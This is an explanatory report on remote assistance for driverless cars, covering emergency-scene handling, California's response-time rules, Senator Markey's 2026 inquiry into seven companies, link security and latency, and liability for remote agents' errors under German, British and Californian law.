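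Remote staff can only advise a Waymo to move, and its ADS may well reject that advice when the street is full of people, hoses and fire engines. Moving the car may also make things worse. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Tesla's staff can drive a car out remotely, but they have to rely on delayed video.

According to Waymo's guide, opening a door stops the car from driving itself, and crews may break a window if they need to get in at once. But the gear selector and parking brake don't respond until Waymo's staff authorise manual mode, so an officer who gets in without contacting Waymo has immobilised the car and can't drive it out of the way. To get authorisation, the officer phones the hotline or presses a button on the steering wheel that prompts a call from Waymo. If nobody can reach Waymo, the guide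 tells crews to move the car by whatever means are appropriate and warns that this will probably damage its sensors.

First responders can move a driverless car by driving it manually. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable drove away an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews, according to *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). But this takes someone away from the emergency, and that person has to know the procedure. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. The method also requires a steering wheel and pedals, which Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi doesn't have.

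### On hold in San Francisco

The officer in Austin got help from Waymo within about half a minute. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had more trouble reaching the company during the blackout of December 2025, when requests from the cars overwhelmed its remote staff. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

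One of these calls concerned the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers sent it at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m. to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 p.m. to ask when its field team would arrive. Somebody had evidently taken the first request, so a faster answer alone wouldn't have cleared the road. The crew also needed permission to drive the car, or a worker close enough to move it.

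Thirty-one calls in five hours is only about one every ten minutes and, even with the time on hold, would have kept a single line busy for about half the period. Two or three people assigned only to these dispatchers could probably have answered nearly all the calls promptly, though Waymo may also have had calls from police and fire crews in the street. The hotline had already failed during another city emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

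### When the remote agent calls 911

An empty car has nobody on board to call for help after a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a nine-year-old girl who had hurried into the road from between two stopped vehicles. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb farther up the street, where it waited for the police, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

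Waiting in the lane was the safer choice because the girl had walked to the kerb on the car's right, and pulling over at once might have taken the car towards her. The NTSB hasn't published how long the Santa Monica car waited or what the agent checked before moving it.

### Who can give the car an order

People at an emergency may want different things from the same car. An officer may wave it forward while a firefighter wants it to stay off a hose. The person next to the car usually has the best view of it, but a dispatcher may know that ambulances are about to use the street it would turn onto.

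California's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, recognises dispatchers, police officers and other first responders as "emergency response officials". The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* includes ambulance crews among first responders. Any of these officials can ask the company's staff to stop the car, move it or let them move it. But if the car has an override system that lets someone on the spot take control, the code guarantees access only to law enforcement and firefighters, so paramedics still have to go through the company.

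The car or its remote staff must also distinguish real officials from impostors. Anyone can buy a reflective vest, scan the code on a Waymo's window or find the hotline number online. The risk depends on what an impostor can get the car to do. People can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so obeying a false order to stop adds little risk, unless the impostor wants to rob the passenger. If an impostor waves the car forward, the ADS can still check for obstacles. Manual mode needs the strictest check because it gives the impostor full control of the car, perhaps with someone inside.

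It would be hard for software to identify police officers from appearance alone, because most people who gesture at cars aren't officers. If, to take invented numbers, 100 out of 10,000 were, a program that recognised 95 per cent of officers and mislabelled 2 per cent of everyone else as officers would label 95 officers correctly and 198 other people wrongly. About two-thirds of the people it labelled as officers would not be officers. An identification would be much more likely to be correct if there were a patrol car with flashing lights nearby.

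Waymo's guide requires responders to verify their identity "if requested", so its staff decide whether to ask. An agent could look for a uniform through the cameras, ask for a badge number or phone the officer's dispatch centre. The call is the hardest check for an impostor to pass, but it could take minutes, and San Francisco's dispatchers received about 40 per cent more 911 calls than usual on the day of the blackout. Police radios or phones could instead send the car an encrypted code. Every agency would then have to issue the codes and quickly cancel those on lost devices.

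The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". The Vehicle Code's section on emergency access doesn't specify how staff should verify a person beside the car.

### Keeping cars out of the area

Dispatchers can also send companies an electronic "avoid the area" message, which California calls an emergency geofencing message. It includes the address, junction or coordinates of the area and how long cars must keep away. The company marks the area on its map and instructs its fleet to route around it, or to leave if already inside. This can spare crews from dealing with cars one by one, provided the cars still have a connection.

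In Austin, the city expected companies to mark off about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told the hearing that the area on 1 March was "significantly smaller". How quickly a company acts also matters, because a car at 25 mph covers 1,000 feet in about 27 seconds. If the company takes two minutes to pass on the message, a car in free-flowing traffic can travel 4,400 feet at that speed, far enough to reach the scene from well outside the area.

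A car that receives the message in time may still get in the way as it leaves. The car on Nueces Street was already turning away from a road blockage when it stopped in front of the ambulance.

During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about a fire. By 5:43 p.m., a Waymo was fully blocking a nearby street and holding up a fire crew. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold with the company. Wang reports that at the city's March hearing, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" from that evening.

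### California's time limits

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has set time limits for companies that operate driverless cars.

| What the company must do | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer its emergency phone line | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official using the car's voice link to a person | 30 seconds |
| Tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Two minutes after the message |
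| Give officials what they need to start sending such messages | 30 business days after they ask |

The person who answers must know the car's situation. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it or make it move as the official directs. The company must also train police and firefighters to use any override system. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, apart from some that carry passengers, are exempt from the voice-link and override requirements, but their operators still need the phone line.

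The Department of Motor Vehicles included these duties in its permit rules, adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must also publish instructions that let crews remove a car from the road "independently or in concert with" remote staff. The "or" appears to allow a procedure like the one in Waymo's guide, in which a crew can't drive the car until the company agrees.

Neither 30-second limit covers how long the car takes to move. Waymo's response in Austin might well have met California's standard, even though the car was in the way for more than 30 seconds. The two-minute limit similarly applies to sending the instruction, not to getting the cars out. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. If the cars don't comply, the department can suspend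 or restrict the company's permit, for example by limiting the fleet or requiring a person in each car.

The law's requirement for a voice link may be open to challenge. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech point out that it concerns vehicle design, which federal law may reserve for NHTSA. A successful challenge on that ground wouldn't obviously affect the rules on the phone line or its staffing.

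Texas doesn't let its cities write their own rules for driverless cars, so Austin can only request a 1,000-foot area. The state has introduced licensing and a requirement for emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and threatened enforcement against companies that don't address significant safety concerns. It called for meetings with developers by the end of the month but set no response times.

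## The US Senate inquiry of 2026 and what outsiders can check

Much of what outsiders know about remote staff has come out after something went wrong. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked the companies directly. He was acting on his own, not through a committee investigation with subpoenas, so the companies could choose what to answer.

### Fourteen questions to seven companies

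On 3 February, Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often cars request help, how often the answer changes a car's plan, where the agents work, how long messages take and how the companies protect the link. He also requested details of every crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to.

The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the company's agents work overseas, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican House member, also raised concerns about the agents in the Philippines. Others thought the reaction was overblown. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) describes hearing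 from three people who were pleased that Waymo had been "caught out". Waymo had already explained the service in its 2024 blog post, so the new information was mainly the location of some of the agents.

All seven companies replied by 26 March, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report five days later. The companies wrote most freely about hiring, drug tests and working hours. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo randomly tests 45 per cent of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months.

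In his letter, Markey compared remote agents to aircraft dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground and whose profession is regulated. Ryan McNamara, a Waymo vice president and former naval aviator, replied that dispatchers follow a whole flight, whereas an agent answers one request and moves on. The jobs do differ in that way, but Markey's argument for regulation is based on the agent's influence over a vehicle, which doesn't depend on how long the agent watches it.

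### How the companies avoided giving a number

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, and that different companies' figures aren't comparable. Nuro warned that details could create security weaknesses or expose private information, and Waymo called its figures trade secrets. Motional and Zoox described when their cars request help but not how often. Tesla did not address the question in its letter.

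They could all have worked it out, because every one of them told Markey that it logs its remote sessions.

The question about crashes and near misses drew little more information. Motional answered clearly that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to one. Aurora repeated that its agents don't operate the trucks, which leaves open whether bad advice has ever contributed to an incident. May Mobility and Zoox referred to the crash reports they file with NHTSA, but those reports don't include cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

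Waymo treated its answer as confidential. Five weeks earlier, one of its agents had given the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, and the public learned of the mistake from the NTSB. Tesla didn't answer this question either. By then, its remote employees had driven two cars into objects, and Tesla still kept its written accounts of both crashes confidential.

### What a count would show

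Cruise had been more open in 2023. That November, a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company told CNBC that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles on average. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote online that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He added that they often started a session before it was clear they needed help, and resolved many before a person got involved.

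The two figures describe the same fleet, but "every four to five miles" suggests that people were constantly stepping in, while "3 per cent of the time" suggests that they hardly mattered. If the cars averaged 12 mph, they would take about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles, and 3 per cent of that is about 40 seconds.

Waymo's fleet drives about 340 miles for each hour an agent works. If its cars requested help as often per mile as Cruise's did, each agent would receive about 76 requests an hour, or one every 47 seconds. Agents could keep up if the cars resolved most of the requests before an agent responded, so Waymo's rate could be as high as Cruise's was.

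A count also depends on which events the company includes. Markey's letter cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The senator's office says the reason for the gap is unclear. Most likely, the two figures cover different events. California's disengagement reports cover test drives in which the ADS fails or the driver has to take over for safety, so they need not include cases where a remote agent only answers a car's question.

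Even with a common definition, the total number of requests can be misleading. Suppose one fleet makes 200 requests per 1,000 miles. The cars resolve 180 themselves, agents confirm the car's plan in 18, and agents change the car's path in two. A second fleet makes only 20 requests over the same distance, but agents change the path in ten of them. Judged by total requests, the second fleet appears ten times as independent, even though agents change its cars' paths five times as often.

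Publishing only the total number of help requests could make the cars less safe. A company could lower its total by making its cars request help less often, and a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help adds nothing to the total. This supports the companies' objection to publishing a single number, but it is also a reason to publish the types and outcomes of requests.

### How long the signals take

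The companies' replies allow a partial comparison of latency. The figures below are one-way delays on the link and exclude the agent's thinking time.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |
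| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and the company hasn't published how much longer. The most important gap in the table is Tesla's, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff can drive a car remotely.

Markey's office compares these delays with 300 milliseconds, the delay at which research suggests remote driving can become dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, but suggests that May Mobility's 500 milliseconds may be too slow.

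The research on steering doesn't support that, because a car that has stopped to ask a question doesn't move during the delay. If the agent needs 30 seconds to understand the scene, half a second of network delay adds less than 2 per cent to the wait. Old pictures can matter when the car is moving or the scene is changing quickly, as in the LAVQA experiment, but even then the agent's thinking time usually delays the answer far more than the network does.

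The more useful question in Markey's letter was how long a car waits before a person starts dealing with its request. Waymo came closest to answering when it gave an average of "a matter of seconds" from request to reply, but an average can hide long waits when many cars need help at once. During the San Francisco blackout, the link may have been as fast as usual while cars waited in a long queue for a free agent.

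### Does it matter that some agents are abroad?

Waymo told Markey that physical distance matters much less than the route a signal takes through the network, and pointed out that its American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. But a signal in optical fibre crosses 1,000 miles in about eight milliseconds, which would hardly show in these figures. Manila is about 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, so a signal takes at least 55 milliseconds to get there. Distance therefore accounts for at least half of the extra 100 milliseconds, so Markey's office is right that it matters.

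However, a question and its answer together take only about a fifth of a second longer when the agent is abroad. When a car already waits several seconds for advice, that delay is a weak reason to bring the jobs to the United States.

Markey's office also uses the Austin school bus case to question whether the agent had an American driving licence and an up-to-date picture. The agent was in Michigan, so neither the overseas centres nor their longer delays explain the mistake. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same thing. Markey's office also asks why the car followed the wrong advice, which is a much better question.

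Agents' qualifications may still matter. Half of Waymo's agents hold a Philippine licence, and they may know American road signs less well, despite their training. Motional employs a few agents who cannot get a licence because of a disability. Waymo already measures how often its agents answer correctly, so it could compare its centres on the same types of question. If the agents in the Philippines made no more mistakes than those in Michigan, it would be hard to argue that an American licence was essential.

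### The case for telling the public more

The companies' best defence is that the safety of the whole system matters more than how often people help the cars. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars had 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. That record already includes the effects of the agents' advice, both good and bad.

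A good safety record shows only how the system performs when help is available. One fleet might need an answer from a remote agent every five miles and another every 500, yet both could have the same crash rate on ordinary days. They would cope very differently if the power failed, the network went down or the number of cars doubled without new agents. The frequency of help measures this dependence, which the crash rate doesn't show. The people at risk also include cyclists, pedestrians and ambulance patients, who never chose to use the service.

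Trade secrets justify limiting the detail, but not withholding everything. A company could publish quarterly figures after a delay of several months, grouped into broad types of request. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections", so it might share more with a regulator. That would be better than nothing, but outsiders would depend on the regulator to notice problems and act on them.

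Senator Markey wrote in a letter to NHTSA that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He asked the agency to investigate how companies use them. His office published the letter with the report (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### Protecting the link

False instructions could mislead a driverless car, so the car has to verify who sent each one. Tesla and Waymo require their agents to confirm their identity with a physical device when they log in. May Mobility requires the car and the centre to check each other's digital certificates, which work like identity cards that are very hard to forge.

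The car also has to check that an instruction is new. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "proceed" message and resend it an hour later, when a child is crossing. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. One way to do this is to put a time and a single-use number in each message, so the car can discard anything old or repeated.

Identity checks don't help if the attacker has stolen an agent's account, or if the agent is the attacker. The company therefore has to limit what any one account can do. Waymo gives agents access only to the tools they have qualified to use, and the agents can't change those permissions. Before Tesla's cars accept remote commands, they check the quality of the connection and their own condition. The ADS can also refuse an unsafe path, but it can't catch every false answer, as the school bus case showed.

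Markey warns in his letter that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". This seems exaggerated for Waymo, whose agents respond to requests and can't start driving a car. If 35 agents abroad each answered a request every 30 seconds, intruders who replaced them could mislead up to 70 cars a minute, and each car would still check for obstacles. That would be serious, but Waymo could cut the centre off and send its requests elsewhere. An attacker who controlled the servers that relay instructions might reach the whole fleet, even if every agent worked in the United States.

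Good records help investigators work out what happened. Aurora starts recording as soon as an agent opens its remote assistance software, and it links the session to that agent. A company can make records harder to alter without detection by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the previous entry, and lodging copies of the fingerprints with an outsider. If someone later changed an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match the copies.

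The same records can threaten people's privacy. A driverless car films pedestrians without their consent, and in some services, though not Motional's, the agent can also see or hear the passengers. May Mobility doesn't keep the raw data it streams to agents after a session ends, but it records the agents' screens during shifts, and those recordings presumably contain some of the same images. Deleting everything would protect passers-by but make it impossible to check whether an agent had answered correctly. A reasonable compromise is to keep the video for a short time, keep it longer after an incident, and log everyone who watches it.

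Several standards apply to this work. Tesla says its security framework is certified under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers managing cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. May Mobility cites SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing how companies protect data. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's 2023 best practice covers remote assistance itself, but Markey's office complains that it doesn't identify the risks remote assistance could introduce. In Europe and Japan, UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing cybersecurity before they can sell new types of car. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. A company can comply with any of these standards even if its remote agents often give wrong answers.

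### Trusted and trustworthy

Waymo opened its reply to Markey by stating its mission "to be the world's most trusted driver". People trust a service when they are willing to rely on it, and a service is trustworthy when that reliance is justified. An advertising campaign can increase trust, and a Senate report can reduce it, without changing how safe the cars are.

Few American drivers trusted self-driving vehicles before the inquiry. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13 per cent said they would trust one enough to ride in it, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, and about 60 per cent said they were afraid to. These figures concern self-driving vehicles in general, so they don't show whether people feel safer when they know someone is available to help.

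Telling riders about remote staff could raise or lower their trust in the service. A nervous passenger may be glad to have someone to call, while another may conclude that the car can't manage alone. Researchers could test this by randomly dividing riders into three groups. They would tell one group nothing about remote staff, tell another that a person is on call, and tell the last that this person can advise the car but can't drive it. If the second group trusted the service much more than the third, some of that trust would probably come from a mistaken belief that the remote person can drive the car.

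Minneapolis is considering an ordinance that would require companies to pay human safety monitors at least the minimum wage to sit in self-driving cars (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). Unlike a remote operator, a monitor in the car sees the street directly and doesn't depend on a network. But paying one person per car would remove most of the savings that make a driverless taxi attractive to its owner.

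### What an outsider would need

To judge whether remote assistance deserves trust, an outsider would need the number of miles driven and at least the following figures.

| Figure | What it would help to judge |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, by type | How often the cars ask for help, and with what |
| Share that the car resolves before anyone answers | How many requests are only precautions |
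| Share of answers that change the car's movement | How much people influence the driving |
| Typical wait and longest 1 per cent of waits, including in the busiest hour | Whether there are enough agents |
| Agents' error rate, by question and centre | Whether the training works and whether location matters |
| Share of wrong answers that the ADS rejects | Whether the car catches people's mistakes |
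| Crashes, near misses and traffic violations soon after an answer | How much harm the mistakes do |

Someone independent would have to check these against the companies' logs. Measuring the share of wrong answers that the ADS rejects also requires a deliberate test, because in normal service nobody may notice a mistake that the car accepts. A company could feed wrong answers to the ADS in a simulator. If the ADS rejected 3,000 in a row, an auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong answers of the same kind.

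Which wrong answers the test uses matters more than how many. Any decent ADS will reject an instruction to drive into a wall, so the test should concentrate on questions the car sent to a remote human because it couldn't answer them itself, such as whether a bus's lights are flashing or which lane the cones close.

### Bills and rules since the inquiry

When the report came out, Markey promised a bill on where agents work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report. He doesn't appear to have introduced it yet. A later statement from his office, reproduced by Capitol Releases, lists the March report and earlier bills on vehicle safety but not this one.

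One of those earlier bills, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies report their mileage, unplanned stops and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Markey introduced it in January, before the inquiry began. Any fair comparison needs the mileage data, but the reports wouldn't show how often people help the cars.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill in Congress, would go further on driverless lorries. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a clause that would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be in the United States or its territories. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes what appears to be the same proposal, which would also count time spent monitoring a driverless commercial vehicle as driving time.

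Federal rules limit lorry drivers to 11 hours of driving in a shift. Aurora's agents already work in the United States, but their 12-hour shifts might be too long under the bill, depending on how long their breaks are and whether waiting for a request counts as monitoring.

Other federal proposals deal with how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing safety requirements for driverless cars on the road. A House bill introduced in July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026).

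The most direct local proposal is a revised bill from November in Washington, DC, which would let the city limit remote operators' hours, require them to hold a driving licence and set the number of operators per car (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). To choose a sensible ratio, the city would need to know how often the cars request help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

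## Who is responsible under German, British and Californian law

A driverless car has no driver to fine or sue, so the law has to make someone else responsible. Germany, Britain and California do this differently, as a hypothetical case shows.

A driverless car stops at a red portable traffic light at some roadworks. The car can't determine whether the light controls its lane or a side road, so it sends the question to a remote agent. The agent looks at the video for eight seconds and wrongly answers that the light is for the side road. The car passes the red light and hits an oncoming cyclist round a bend, breaking the cyclist's leg.

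### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 cars in operating areas that the authorities have approved. These cars have no driver, but each must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the ADS from outside and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously.

*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains the German rules. If a car can't go on without breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, suggest possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it doesn't endanger traffic. The car must then check the manoeuvre itself, and if it would endanger people, the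 car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. American companies describe this kind of refusal as a design feature, but Germany requires it for a permit.

The traffic light case doesn't fit these rules neatly. They deal with manoeuvres that a supervisor approves, but this agent only answered a question about a light, and the car made its own plan. A court might treat the answer as approval of the manoeuvre that followed, or it might decide that nobody approved it and that the car broke the rule.

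The cyclist could claim compensation without waiting for the court to choose. German law makes a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, liable for the harm it causes, whether or not anyone was at fault. For a robotaxi, the keeper would normally be the operating company. The keeper is liable even if a software error caused the harm, and the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated cars, liability for injuries is capped at €10 million, twice the usual limit.

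The technical supervisor is liable only if the cyclist can show that the supervisor negligently or deliberately breached their duties. The keeper must also insure the supervisor against such claims. The legal scholars Kleemann and Arzt (2021) noted in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the law as a whole places responsibility mainly on keepers, whose duties a private owner could hardly fulfil.

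After paying the cyclist, the insurer may try to recover the money from the manufacturer, for example by arguing that the car should have stayed where it was. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, such claims often fail because insurers can't prove a specific fault in complex software and have limited access to its data. The Act requires the keeper to store useful evidence, including the delay on the link and any commands or information sent to the car from outside, but it isn't clear how much of this an insurer may see under data protection law. New European rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product and make defects easier to prove when the technology is very complex.

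Running the red light is harder to punish. A human driver who passed a light that had been red for more than a second would normally be fined at least €200 and lose their licence for a month. That penalty applies to the driver, and the technical supervisor doesn't legally count as one. The authorities could fine the company if its managers had failed to supervise their staff properly, but that is much harder to prove than that the car ran a red light.

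The agent could still face a criminal charge, because negligently injuring someone is a crime in Germany for anyone, not only for drivers. Prosecutors would have to show that a careful agent who saw the same picture would have answered correctly. They could also investigate the engineers and managers, but the agent's mistake would be the easiest to find.

German courts have had little chance to settle these questions. On 27 April 2026, no car in the country had a Level 4 operating permit, though several cities had trials under separate test permits.

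### Germany's rules for remote drivers

In Germany, a person who steers a car remotely comes under different rules, set out in the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). That person is legally the driver while they are steering the car or should be. The rules took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

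If a remote driver had taken the car through the red light, the police could fine that person like any other driver. The keeper would still be liable to the cyclist, and so would the remote driver, unless the driver could prove that they had taken proper care. By contrast, the cyclist would have to prove that a technical supervisor had been careless.

Because of the words "ought to be", a remote driver who stops paying attention or lets go of the wheel halfway through a junction remains the driver. It is less clear whether this also applies when the link fails, since a person can't have a duty to steer a car that no longer receives their commands. The driver might still be at fault for driving too fast for a poor connection. The rules measure the data delay by the distance in metres that the car covers without the driver's control as a result. Remote drivers must learn the causes and effects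 of latency and how to compensate for it.

The car, the equipment and the remote driver must all be in Germany, and each car needs one permit for the vehicle and another for the area where it will drive. The keeper must also pay for independent research on how the service affects road safety and the remote drivers. Few other places require companies to study the effects on drivers. The research must produce yearly reports and a final one after three years.

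### Britain's two responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two organisations. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the car's manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. To get a car authorised, this company must satisfy the government that the car can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic laws, so running one red light wouldn't prove that the car had fallen below the standard. The company must keep the car up to standard for as long as it is authorised.

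Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", someone on board who may have to take over but isn't liable for how the car drives itself. A car without one also needs a licensed operator. The operator has to detect and deal with problems during the journey, so it would normally employ the remote agents. A robotaxi company could take on both roles.

Under the Act, a car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. The agent who misread the traffic light neither controlled the car's motion nor monitored it in this way, so the car was still driving itself and the agent was probably not its driver. The government could order the authorised company or the operator to prevent a repeat, require it to compensate people, or impose a financial penalty. In serious cases it could suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

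When an agent's wrong answer and a weak software safeguard both contributed, it is an open question which organisation should bear the penalty. The operator was responsible for the agent's training and working conditions, and the authorised company was responsible for the software that accepted the answer. If they are separate businesses, each has a reason to blame the other, and their contract may determine who finally pays.

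The cyclist's claim is simpler. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must pay when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The car only has to be a partial cause, so the insurer couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that an agent had also contributed. The insurer could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The 2024 Act left most of the detail to regulations that ministers had yet to write. In 2025 the government brought forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses to spring 2026, but planned to have the full scheme in place only in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it was still asking for evidence on how to license operators and apply penalties. The Act outlines fairly clearly who will be responsible, but the qualifications of a remote agent and the size of a fine are not yet specified.

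British law has no comparable scheme for remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found that existing law didn't expressly prohibit driving a car beyond the driver's line of sight. It recommended banning remote driving from abroad, because the police would struggle to prosecute a driver in another country. It also thought remote drivers shouldn't face prosecution for problems they couldn't control, such as a failed connection.

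### California's notice without a fine

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver to give it to. Since 1 July 2026, police in California who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. Under Californian law, "manufacturer" includes the company that installs the ADS.

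The notice works differently from a ticket. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the officer leaves it with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company then has 72 hours to pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report the complaint against itself. The rules set no penalty for the violation.

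The department told reporters that it will investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix (The Washington Times, 2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, which can cost the company far more than a fine. In November 2026, for example, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. However, the company may face no penalty if one of its cars runs a single red light.

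An officer also has to observe a violation to issue a notice, so a recording from a school bus camera wouldn't be enough. But the department can investigate without a notice. Inside Global Tech points out that the department can also demand information from a company about traffic violations and other risky behaviour.

The injured cyclist would be worse off in California than in Germany or Britain. California has no special rule making an insurer or keeper pay regardless of fault, so the cyclist would have to show that the company or its agent was negligent, or that the car was defective. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, but the DMV's rules also let companies use contractors as agents, so a company could argue that another business is responsible. The argument might fail, but it could make the case slower and more expensive.

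In California, there should at least be money to pay a successful claim, because the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to prove that they can pay damages through insurance, a bond or their own funds. State law sets the amount at $5 million. Each car must also record its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. This data would show the light and the cyclist, but it needn't include the question the car sent or what was on the agent's screen. A German keeper's records are more likely to show those.

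### Who may do the work in California

California now has separate rules for remote drivers and remote assistants (its term for remote agents), and they apply to both test cars and commercial services. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the qualifications, which are much stricter for remote drivers.

| | Remote driver in Germany | Remote driver in California | Remote assistant in California |
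|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | European Union, EEA or Swiss licence, held for three years | Valid licence, held for three years | Valid licence |
| Driving record | No more than three penalty points | No more than one point and no injury crash at fault in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No requirement |
| Employment | Employee of the car's keeper | Employee, contractor or other person the company appoints | Same as for a remote driver |
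| Place of work | Germany | May be abroad | May be abroad |

The last row is based on the department's assurance to the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence is valid for this work. In Germany, a remote driver must also be at least 21 and meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers.

Both groups in California need training and a certificate for each type of task. Companies must tell the department how they assign requests and decide how many agents to have available. A company's safety case must also state the average and maximum latency between a car and its agents. The regulator will therefore receive some of the figures that the companies refused to give Senator Markey, though the rules don't set a minimum number of agents per car.

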